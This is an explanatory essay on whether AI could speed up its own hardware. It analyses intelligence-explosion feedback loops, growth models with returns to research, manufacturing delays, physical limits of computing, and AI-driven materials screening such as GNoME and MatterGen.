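# Could AI speed up its own hardware? Materials discovery, photonic computing and the growth of training compute

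## The proposed loop and the hardware it would improve

The hardware loop is a proposed feedback process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves computing hardware, the better hardware makes it possible to train better AI, and that AI improves the hardware further. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any human at intellectual work could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Recent writing about such an explosion mostly concerns software, but some forecasts give better chips a large part in it. AI might contribute to the search for new semiconductor materials and to photonic computing, which does part of a computer's arithmetic with light.

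Hardware affects these forecasts through training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second (FLOP/s). Developers can raise training compute by buying more chips or running them for longer. Better hardware gives them more FLOP/s for the same money or electricity. The question is whether AI can improve hardware fast enough to change the pace of AI progress.

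The loop is easiest to judge as a chain of stages:

AI research work → candidate material or design → working device → production chip → installed computers → training compute → better AI → more AI research work

Suppose a model picks one promising crystal out of millions of candidates. Chemists have to make it, and engineers have to build a working transistor or optical switch from it. A factory then has to make the device by the billion, with few enough defects that the chips can sell. Cloud companies have to buy the chips and find power and cooling for them. Only then can a developer use the extra FLOP/s for a training run, and the resulting model has to be better specifically at finding crystals or designing chips. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risk, warns that better performance on general tasks may not improve the research activities that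 hold development back.

A gain can shrink at any of these stages, and each stage takes time. A better circuit layout enters the chain later than a new crystal does, because an existing factory can often make it.

### Three loops with different delays

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought. The loops differ in what AI would improve, and so in whose work AI would have to take over.

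| Loop | What AI improves | Jobs AI would take over | Main delay before the gain returns to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training algorithms, data and ways of using a trained model | All AI researchers | Training a new model, about three months |
| Chip technology | The quality of each chip | All computing hardware researchers, at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Fitting the new technology into factories and making a stock of chips, many months |
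| Chip production | The number of chips | All labour for building and running chip factories, including mining the raw materials | Building new factories, years |

Chip technology sits in the middle because it requires changes to existing factories but no new ones. A company can use a software improvement for its next research task almost at once, but a better chip design does nothing for AI until a factory has made the chips. Forethought also expects AI to take over chip research later than software research. Much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice inside semiconductor companies, where AI developers cannot easily collect it as training data. The tasks are also more varied, and many of the experiments happen in a physical laboratory.

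The length of the middle delay is open to dispute. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles lasting years, so they focus on software. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) says developing a chip can take over two years and cost more than $100 million. AI might shorten the design work within those two years, but "many months" still looks like the optimistic end of the range.

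Delays within the chip technology loop also vary widely. According to Forethought's appendix, a factory can often start on a new Nvidia design without delay. An advance at ASML, which makes the machines that print circuit patterns, has to wait until ASML has built the new machines and chipmakers have installed them. Advances in basic materials science sometimes take a very long time to reach chips. Forethought argues that this slow work need not hold back the rest of the loop, since chip design and ASML's research seem to drive more of the progress. If that is right, slow progress in AI-driven materials discovery would not stall the loop, but fast progress would not do much for it soon either. Delays in photonic computing would depend on the device. An optical circuit that suits an existing factory resembles ordinary chip design, while one that needs a new light-emitting material has to start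 with the slower materials research.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes another feedback loop, a financial one, in which more chips earn AI companies more revenue, which pays for more chips. By its figures, frontier AI companies expand their computing power by a factor of about three to four each year, and their revenues have grown by a factor of four to five each year. This loop can continue even if AI never improves the chips themselves. Fast growth in training compute is therefore weak evidence for a hardware loop, because spending can explain it.

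### What is inside an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is largely multiplying big tables of numbers. A current example is Nvidia's Rubin GPU, or graphics processing unit, a name that comes from the chips' original use. A chip's FLOP/s figure is hard to interpret without the number format, because the same chip can be much faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia rates Rubin at 35 quadrillion FLOP/s for training with four-bit numbers, and at 4 quadrillion with the more precise sixteen-bit numbers.

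The arithmetic happens in transistors, tiny switches that an electrical signal turns on and off. A Rubin GPU has 336 billion of them on two pieces of silicon, according to Nvidia's Kyle Aubrey in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. Current flows through a part of the transistor called the channel, and a new channel material could let transistors keep shrinking as silicon approaches its limits. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) reviews one family of candidates, two-dimensional semiconductors, which are only an atom or a few atoms thick. Researchers have already built simple microprocessors from them, but the review describes a "valley of death" between excellent single transistors and functional chips.

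Metal wires called interconnects join the transistors, and an insulating material, the dielectric, keeps the wires apart. Every signal must charge the insulated gap between neighbouring wires, which takes time and energy, and thinner wires have more resistance. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, says the industry switched from aluminium to copper wires more than 20 years ago and paired them with "low-k" dielectrics, insulators that store less charge. A metal that conducts well in extremely thin wires, or an insulator that stores even less charge, would make signals faster and reduce the energy needed to send them. The trade report *New Materials Target Interconnect Performance and On-Chip Photonics* (James, 2026) includes candidates of both kinds. Dielectrics also separate the controlling electrode from the channel inside each transistor.

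The numbers that a model works on sit mostly in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips with wires running vertically through them. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of it and can read 19.2 trillion bytes per second. At its four-bit training speed, the chip can do about 1,800 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so software has to reuse each byte many times or the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Electrical leakage is one obstacle to shrinking memory cells, so a material that leaks less could let manufacturers store more in the same space.

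Packaging holds the processor and memory together. In leading AI chips, the processor and its memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. Glass is a possible alternative base for the package, and it can guide light. Fanatical Futurist's *Researchers show future AI chips could be built on glass* (2026) quotes an AMD engineer who expects light to carry signals between chips in a package using far less energy than copper.

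Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange results over links. Each Rubin GPU has 3 trillion bytes per second of link capacity to the other 71 in its rack, but only 0.45 trillion to the network beyond. Electrical links also have a shorter reach at higher data rates, as Stanford Emerging Technology Review explains, so optical links already cover the longer distances and are being brought closer to the chip. Aubrey describes an Nvidia network switch with co-packaged optics, which puts the parts that turn electrical signals into light in the same package as the switch chip. Silicon is poor at emitting light, so new materials could help. A more ambitious plan is the photonic processor, a chip that uses light to do part of the arithmetic itself.

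Nearly all the electricity this equipment uses becomes heat. A rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's previous generation gives off 120 kilowatts, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review, while an average American household draws about one. Cold air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through plates against the chips. Materials that conduct heat well could help with cooling. *Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) examines an interposer made of hexagonal boron nitride, an insulator that carries heat along its layers about five times as well as silicon does. At the time, nobody had tried one in a stacked AI chip. Energy matters as much as heat. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt site, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of everything else at the site. If the grid connection limits a site's power,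 the site can only get more FLOP/s by doing more operations per joule.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that memory made up 63% of component costs for the leading American chip designers at the end of 2025. Packaging made up 15%, and processor dies only 13–14%. A discovery that halved the cost of processor dies would therefore cut total component costs by about 7%. A faster processor could be worth far more, provided the memory kept up. Epoch AI also expects the current memory shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Until it eases, cheaper processor dies alone would not let anyone build many more accelerators.

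### Who would have to adopt a new material

It takes many companies to make an accelerator. Nvidia designs the circuits with specialised software and owns no chip factory. A foundry manufactures the chips under contract. The main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which did 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, and also packages the processors with their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Toolmakers such as Applied Materials and ASML supply the factories with machines, and ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Materials suppliers sell wafers, gases, chemicals and polishing slurries.

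OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* attributes about half of the semiconductor industry's added value to design and nearly two-thirds of its capital spending to wafer manufacturing. Design is easier for AI to enter than manufacturing because it needs comparatively little physical equipment.

A design change can involve just the designer and the foundry, but a new material involves almost everyone in the supply chain. A supplier has to produce it in bulk and at high purity. A toolmaker needs a machine that lays it down evenly, and the designer may have to redraw circuits to suit it. The foundry has to handle process integration, which means fitting a new material or step into a complete manufacturing sequence without harming reliability or yield (the share of chips that work). Glass packaging gives some idea of how long this can take. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of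 Technology began work on it in 2009, a South Korean chemicals company later built a factory for it, and in 2026 Fanatical Futurist still presented it as a prospect for future AI chips.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for a hardware loop often conflate three claims: that AI helps improve hardware, that the improved hardware helps improve AI, and that this feedback makes progress accelerate. AI could help improve hardware without benefiting from it, and even if AI did benefit, progress might not accelerate.

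AI's help with hardware is the easiest part of the loop to establish. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, the company's own AI chip, and that it was applying the same approach to AMD hardware.

For that help to feed back, the improved hardware has to reach AI developers and let them build AI that is better at hardware work. This needs separate evidence, as Jalapeño shows. Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs models after they are trained, so improving it adds to training compute only indirectly, for instance by freeing other chips for training runs. Some feedback of this kind is decades old. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips already power better chip design tools. AI could increase the share of the work that passes through the loop by taking over tasks that human engineers do now.

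AI and its hardware can keep improving each other while the gains shrink. In an invented example, AI makes chips 20% faster, the AI trained on those chips adds another 10%, the next adds 5%, and each later gain is half the one before. Chips keep improving forever but never reach 1.5 times their original speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses formal models of AI research to make the same point, that explosive growth may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. For hardware, the outcome depends heavily on the returns to research, or *r*, the number of times hardware performance per dollar doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Progress can speed up if *r* is above one. Forethought gives the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of accelerating on its own, assuming that AI does all the research and that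 neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

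## When a hardware loop speeds up and when it fades

Two effects pull against each other in a hardware loop. Better hardware pays for more AI research, but engineers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last. Economists put both effects into one formula:

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

*A* is hardware performance per dollar, and *g* is its growth rate. *R* is the research input, either human researchers or an equivalent amount of AI work, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the research input doubles the growth rate. At lower values, the growth rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as hardware gets better. The returns to research, *r*, equal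 λ/β. This matches the earlier definition of *r*, because at λ = 1 the formula implies that performance doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research doubles.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

Suppose AI does all hardware research on a fixed budget. Doubling hardware performance per dollar then doubles the amount of AI research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning *r* is above one. If *r* is exactly one, hardware improves by a steady percentage each year. If *r* is below one, hardware keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same condition for AI software.

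If λ = 1 and *r* = 5, then β = 0.2 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.8. Each doubling of performance multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, so the next doubling takes only about 57% as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes about 14 months, the third 8 months and the fourth 4.5 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4.7 years. That is impossible, so something the formula leaves out, such as a delay or a physical limit, must eventually slow the growth. With *r* = 0.5, the doublings would instead take two years, then four, then eight.

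A lower λ slows the acceleration but does not change the threshold. At λ = 0.5 and *r* = 5, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

The assumption that twice the hardware produces twice the useful research may be too optimistic. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which AI needs exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. In this scenario, faster chips achieve so little more than the old ones that Intel has no reason to build new factories. In the formula, *R* would barely rise with *A*, and even a high *r* would not keep the loop from fading.

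### When laboratories stay the same size

Hardware research also needs clean rooms, test wafers and measuring instruments, and these do not multiply when AI gets cheaper. Suppose laboratories and tools stay fixed, and let *s* be the weight of AI work in research input, so that 1% more AI work adds *s*% to the total. *R* then rises only as A^s, and growth accelerates only if *s* is greater than 1/*r*. The threshold is 0.2 for *r* = 5 and 0.5 for *r* = 2.

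| Returns to research (*r*) | Share that grows with AI (*s*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 57% |
| 5 | 50% | 81% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 10% | 107% |
| 2 | 100% | 71% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 123% |

For *r* = 5, progress would still accelerate if most of the work stayed in fixed laboratories, so this test looks easy to pass. But the calculation assumes that thinking can replace experiments without limit. At *s* = 50%, a hundred times as much thinking gives ten times the research input, even if the laboratories never get another machine. Engineers can use thought to choose better experiments, but someone eventually has to make the transistor and measure it.

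The loop slows much more if neither thinking nor experiments can make up for a lack of the other. One way to model this is to make research input the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If both start at 1, a hundredfold increase in thinking alone raises research input to only 1.98, and no amount of thinking can raise it above 2. From then on, *R* is nearly constant while improvements keep getting harder to find, so with β = 0.2 each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Such a loop progresses quickly at first and then fades. A higher *r* makes it fade more slowly but does not prevent the fading.

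This bottleneck argument is a common reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes sceptics who expect physical processes in hardware research or production to hold AI progress back. Its main answer is that software could improve quickly on existing chips. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the objection to a hardware loop.

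A better defence is that laboratories need not stay the same size. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns, so hardware does not have to overcome diminishing returns alone. In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors were enough to produce unbounded growth within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but sceptics doubt that it will in chip laboratories.

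### What delay does to growth

The formula also assumes that every improvement feeds back at once. Suppose instead that three years pass between a finished idea and the day AI runs on the resulting chips, and that each cycle doubles performance per dollar. Performance per dollar then grows by 26% a year, since 1.26³ ≈ 2. Even an AI that did all its thinking in an afternoon could raise that rate only by using extra thinking to increase the gain per cycle. A fourfold gain every three years would give 59% a year.

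Growth of 26% a year would not be explosive. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has already been rising by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Companies overlap their projects, so a new chip can come out every year even if each takes three years to develop, but the AI that runs on a chip still arrives three years after the idea for that chip.

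Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show how much delay can matter. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself. It doubled only every two minutes because it could not grow without the 0.6% of neutrons that came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI must behave like uranium, but his fast scenario depends on AI finding improvements it can use quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

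The *r* = 5 example runs into this problem by its third doubling, which takes eight months. Even if a hardware cycle took only one year, each cycle would have to deliver more than a twofold gain to keep up.

Forethought replies that the delays could shrink, because AI would first improve whatever responds fastest and then use the added capability to speed up the slower steps. In its "rapid" scenario, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before the hardware loop begins. In its "gradual" scenario, no software explosion comes first, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only over time. Both scenarios are coherent, but the rapid one requires most of the acceleration to happen before better hardware contributes.

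### What chip history suggests about r

With steady growth, *r* can in principle be estimated by dividing the number of times performance has doubled by the number of times research input has doubled. Forethought reports about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar for each doubling of all hardware research inputs. It expects the figure to be lower for AI, partly because AI would increase only the cognitive part of research input and partly because chips are getting closer to physical limits. It still considers it likely that performance would double more than once for each doubling of input, and bases its 65% chance of acceleration from chip technology alone on this. The chance rises to about 75% if the software loop runs at the same time.

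Forethought calls these numbers very rough. They are the chances that progress accelerates at all, and don't cover when that would happen or how fast progress would get. Forethought treats the delays separately.

A well-known finding seems to contradict the optimistic estimate. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) showed that keeping up roughly the same pace of doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate per researcher, therefore fell by the same factor. These figures use an effective number of researchers, calculated by adding up the research spending of some 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wages of skilled workers.

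The same data give an *r* of about five. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while research input rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, and 21 divided by 4.2 is 5. Each doubling of transistor numbers needed about 14% more researchers than the last to arrive on time. That is a lasting decline in productivity, but in a hardware loop each doubling would supply up to 100% more research. The loop accelerates if research input grows faster than ideas get harder to find, a rate that Bloom and colleagues measured.

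The estimate of five for *r* depends on whose research is counted. The most conservative measure that Bloom and colleagues tried gives an eightfold rise in research input and an *r* of about 7. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold rise and an *r* of about 2.5, which is still well above one. This second measure is a poor guide to the whole industry, however, because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971 and much of the rise reflects Intel's own growth.

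A more serious problem for the estimate is that chipmakers have always benefited from ideas from other fields, such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues point out that this outside help shows up in their data as higher research productivity in semiconductors. If AI sped up chip research but not the outside science, the next doubling could take more research than we would expect from past data.

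Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant rate up to 2014. If, as an illustration, performance came to double every four years instead of two while research input kept growing at its old rate, *r* would settle at about 2.6, and the share of research that has to grow with AI would rise from 20% to about 39%. Progress could still accelerate, but laboratories that didn't grow would be much more likely to prevent it.

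### Whether AI research would follow the same curve

The historical estimate comes from a period when research input grew by about 7% a year. Automation could multiply that input many times over in a year or two, and the estimate is a poor guide to how chip research would respond, because nobody has observed such a jump. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates for AI software rest on flawed data and models. The hardware estimates use the same kind of model, though they have the advantage of decades of data.

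Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more research input speeds up progress only up to the amount that current tools can divide into separate useful tasks and recombine. The standard formula omits this limit, so it allows arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers. In Trammell's example, a robot factory that takes on any number of today's engineers will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because people must find, install and test an improvement before they can build on it.

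The outcome depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep pace with the growth in research input, the usual prediction holds. If they improve more slowly than research input grows but faster than the technology under study, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell writes that economists have barely studied which case applies.

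Chip research looks vulnerable here, since many of its steps have to happen in order. A team makes a test wafer, measures it, changes the recipe and makes another. A million AI researchers could plan a million different wafers, but they would still have to finish the ninth round of tests before they could learn from the tenth. An accurate simulator would help a great deal by letting them run many of the tests at the same time on computers.

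Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers can start work with identical knowledge and share their results without years of training, so the shift from human to machine research could bring a large one-off jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. AI researchers may also get better at choosing what to try, which would speed up even a laboratory that can run only one experiment at a time.

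### How close the physical limits are

The formula sets no limit on hardware improvement, but if the real limits are close, a loop could reach them before acceleration makes much difference. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the remaining room for improvement in FLOP per joule. It puts this at about two orders of magnitude for CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the transistor technology in practically all of today's processors, and about six if technology approaches Landauer's limit.

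Landauer's limit is the least energy a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards nothing in the computer records which it was. Thermodynamics requires this loss of information to be matched by an increase in disorder elsewhere, in the form of heat. At room temperature, a computer can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

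Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. An operation on two eight-bit numbers takes in sixteen bits and outputs eight, so it loses at least eight. Davidson and colleagues allow for a few more in the intermediate steps and round the total to ten, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They estimate that today's chips reach about 10¹³, so the ceiling is about three million times higher, or roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude.

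The limit applies only to operations that lose information. Reversible computing keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could go below that limit. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) discusses reversible circuits because conventional CMOS logic is fast approaching its practical limits in energy efficiency.

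The estimate for the current paradigm matters more in the near term. It comes from a model in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which splits the energy of one operation into two parts. The first is the energy per transistor switch times the number of switches. The second is the energy to charge the wires, which depends on their length, their number, their capacitance (how much charge they store at a given voltage) and the square of the supply voltage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu chose a plausible range for each quantity, repeatedly drew random values from these ranges, and looked at the spread of the results.

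An operation might need anywhere from 30 to 3,000 switches, and the supply voltage might be 0.1 to 0.6 volts. For sixteen-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues' central estimate is about 200 times better than Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times.

Davidson and colleagues took their two orders of magnitude from this work, so the agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. Nvidia's figures for Rubin, a newer chip, allow a rough check. At its four-bit training speed, and counting its share of the site's power, a Rubin GPU does about 14 trillion FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the four-bit limit is about 5 quadrillion, some 350 times higher. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites a 2021 analysis in which Veedrac argues that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. That suggests somewhat less room, though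 density is a different quantity from energy efficiency. About two orders of magnitude is a fair summary of the remaining room, but one or three would not be shocking.

Ho and colleagues give some reasons to think the limits are not close enough to stop the loop early. Energy is only a small part of the cost of computation, so performance per dollar could keep rising after energy efficiency stalls, if chips get cheaper. Developers could also use more energy. A year-long training run at the central estimate of the sixteen-bit limit, using as much energy as the world used in 2021, would perform about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4.

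A hardware loop that accelerated would soon use up the efficiency gains left in CMOS, though. At the recent 40% a year, a 200-fold gain in efficiency takes about 15 years. In the *r* = 5 example, where the first doubling takes two years and there are no delays, it takes less than five. Forethought equates all six orders of magnitude with about two capability jumps the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4, so by that measure the two orders left in CMOS amount to less than one such jump. The other four would need a different kind of device, and quite possibly new materials. Forethought may be right that slow materials research need not hold back the early part of a hardware loop, but a loop that lasted would come to depend on that research.

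## How AI screens candidate materials by computer

Only a tiny fraction of the inorganic crystals that could exist have ever been on a chemist's bench. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which collects experimentally reported crystals, has about 200,000 entries. Screening by computer narrows down the untried ones before anyone has to make them. A typical search goes through five steps:

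1. Software proposes crystals, either by altering known ones or with a generative model.
2. A machine-learned potential, a model that cheaply predicts energies and the forces between atoms, moves the atoms to where they would settle.
3. Density functional theory (DFT), a slower and more accurate quantum-mechanical method, recalculates the energies of the most promising crystals.
4. A comparison with competing materials gives each crystal's energy above the hull, which measures how stable it is.
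5. Filters for the wanted properties, such as hardness or electrical behaviour, leave a shortlist.

Some projects skip a step or change the order.

### Calculating the energy of a crystal

A crystal is a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction. The computer therefore needs only the block's shape, the elements in it and their positions. In a newly proposed crystal, the atoms are usually slightly out of place, so its calculated energy is too high. The software corrects this by "relaxing" the structure. It calculates the force on each atom, moves the atoms a little along those forces, and repeats until the forces almost vanish.

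DFT calculates the forces and the energy from quantum mechanics. An exact calculation is infeasible for most crystals because each electron's motion depends on all the others. DFT instead works with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point. In principle, the density determines the material's lowest energy, but nobody knows the exact formula, so researchers use approximate formulas called functionals. The program starts with an estimated density, calculates how electrons would arrange themselves in the resulting electric field, and repeats the calculation with the new density until the input and output densities match.

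Density functional theory (DFT) calculations take a lot of computation. DFT simulations of moving atoms routinely cover only hundreds of atoms for hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second), according to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). A machine-learned potential does not model the electrons. It learns from finished DFT calculations how the arrangement of an atom's neighbours affects its energy and the force on it.

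DFT results also depend on which approximation, called a functional, the calculation uses. Merchant and colleagues rechecked their new two- and three-element crystals with a more accurate functional, which took about five times as long, and 84% remained stable.

### Energy above the hull

A crystal with a low energy can still be unstable if its atoms could reach a lower energy by separating into other compounds. The hull is the set of lowest energies that known materials and their mixtures can reach.

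In an invented example, elements A and B form only one known compound, AB. Chemists measure the energies in electronvolts (eV) per atom and set both pure elements to zero. On this scale, AB is at −0.40 eV per atom. For comparison, the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.026 eV. On a graph of energy against the share of B, the hull is a straight line from A down to AB and another from AB up to B. Each point on a line is the energy of a mixture of the two materials at its ends.

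Now someone proposes AB₃, at −0.15. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB, with two atoms at −0.40 each, and leave two atoms of pure B at zero. The average would be −0.20, so AB₃ is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull and could release energy by decomposing. Two more candidates do better:

| Candidate | Share of B | Energy (eV per atom) | Compared with the old hull | Compared with the updated hull |
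|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₃B | 25% | −0.22 | 0.02 below | 0.03 above |
| A₂B | 33% | −0.33 | 0.06 below | on the hull |
| AB₃ | 75% | −0.15 | 0.05 above | 0.05 above |

Both A₃B and A₂B have lower energy than any mixture of the old materials. But once A₂B is in the database, the hull runs straight from A to A₂B and is at about −0.25 at A₃B's composition. A₃B would now lower its energy by separating into A₂B and pure A. A crystal on the hull is therefore stable only against the competing materials whose energies someone has already calculated. The same calculation works for three or more elements, with surfaces in place of lines.

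### GNoME and active learning

Google DeepMind's GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) made this kind of search famous in 2023. Its models are graph neural networks, which represent atoms as points and connect nearby ones. Information passes along the connections several times before the network estimates the crystal's total energy. The first networks trained on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results.

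GNoME generated candidate crystals in two ways. The first swapped elements in known crystals, sometimes replacing only some of an element's atoms. If a crystal has two B atoms per unit, replacing just one can give a structure that a full swap would never reach. This method produced over a billion candidates, and partial swaps account for 232,477 of the final stable crystals. The second method started with only a chemical formula. If the model rated the formula as promising, a program tried 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

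The project relied on active learning, in which a model helps choose the data for its own training. In the route that started from known crystals, ten networks estimated the energy of each candidate, and the spread of their estimates measured the uncertainty. The researchers ran DFT on the promising candidates and trained new networks on the results. They also added the new stable crystals to the pool of structures used for later swaps. After six rounds, the average error had fallen from 0.021 to 0.011 eV per atom. The hit rate, the share of DFT-tested candidates that proved stable, rose from under 6% to over 80% for candidates with a known structure, and from under 3% to 33% for those that began as a formula.

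Much of this is due to better models, but the candidates may also have become easier, because close relatives of a newly found stable crystal have a good chance of being stable too. Merchant and colleagues also counted hits by comparison with the Materials Project, which is an easier test than comparison with the hull that includes GNoME's own discoveries.

The same distinction explains GNoME's two main numbers. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with earlier databases, like A₃B and A₂B in the example. Only 381,000 of them, about 17%, were still on the hull after the update, because other GNoME crystals had displaced the rest. The 381,000 brought the total of calculated stable crystals to 421,000, while other groups had raised their total only from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023. GNoME pushed at least 5,000 older entries off the hull, and a later search could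 push GNoME's entries off too.

### MatterGen and design to order

GNoME generates huge numbers of candidates and discards most of them. Microsoft's MatterGen is instead designed to generate crystals that already have the wanted properties. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 607,683 crystals with up to 20 atoms per unit cell. They gradually scrambled each crystal by hiding its elements, shifting its atoms and distorting its cell, and trained a network to reverse these changes. To generate a new crystal, the network starts from a random arrangement and refines it step by step.

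To target a particular property, the researchers add small trainable modules to the network and train it further on crystals for which they know that property. They needed only 5,000 such examples for the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. Two of those examples had a bulk modulus above 400 gigapascals (GPa), a very high value. With a budget of 180 DFT property calculations, MatterGen found 106 new structures above 400 GPa, while screening existing candidates found 40. Zeni and colleagues caution that some of the 106 could be the same alloy in slightly different proportions.

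MatterGen's advantage was clearest in complex chemical systems. With five elements, it found more structures on the hull from 10,240 samples than element swapping did from about 70,000 or random search did from 600,000. With three or four elements, element swapping was often as good or better.

Success rates for such models depend heavily on what counts as stable. Zeni and colleagues accepted crystals up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, and 75% of MatterGen's passed, but only 3% were below the hull. Crystals also have to be new, which conflicts with stability because a model can produce stable crystals by staying close to its training data. *Retaining intermediate element identities enables longer training to improve crystal discovery* (2026) reports that the rival model ADiT generated stable crystals 70% of the time against MatterGen's 46%, but fewer of ADiT's were new. On the combined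 test of stable, unique and new, which doesn't measure usefulness, MatterGen scored 23.8%, ADiT 17.2% and the best model 34.0%.

### How far machine-learned potentials can replace DFT

Microsoft, which also develops a potential called MatterSim, describes general-purpose potentials as orders of magnitude faster than first-principles methods such as DFT. Calculations that used to be impractical now take a few hours. Zeni and colleagues used MatterSim to relax and filter MatterGen's crystals, so they needed DFT only for the crystals that passed. Some researchers rely more heavily on potentials. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that 26.9% of the crystals from a retrained MatterGen were stable, unique and new after relaxation with a potential called Orb. Any systematic error in Orb would affect that figure.

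*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes Elements, one of the larger models of 2026. Its developers trained the billion-parameter model on 125 million arrangements of atoms, most of them away from equilibrium, labelled with their energies and forces. In the developers' tests, Elements predicted forces more accurately than its competitors in all 14 categories of a benchmark covering molecules, crystals and their interfaces. It came second at predicting dielectric properties, which matter for insulators in chips.

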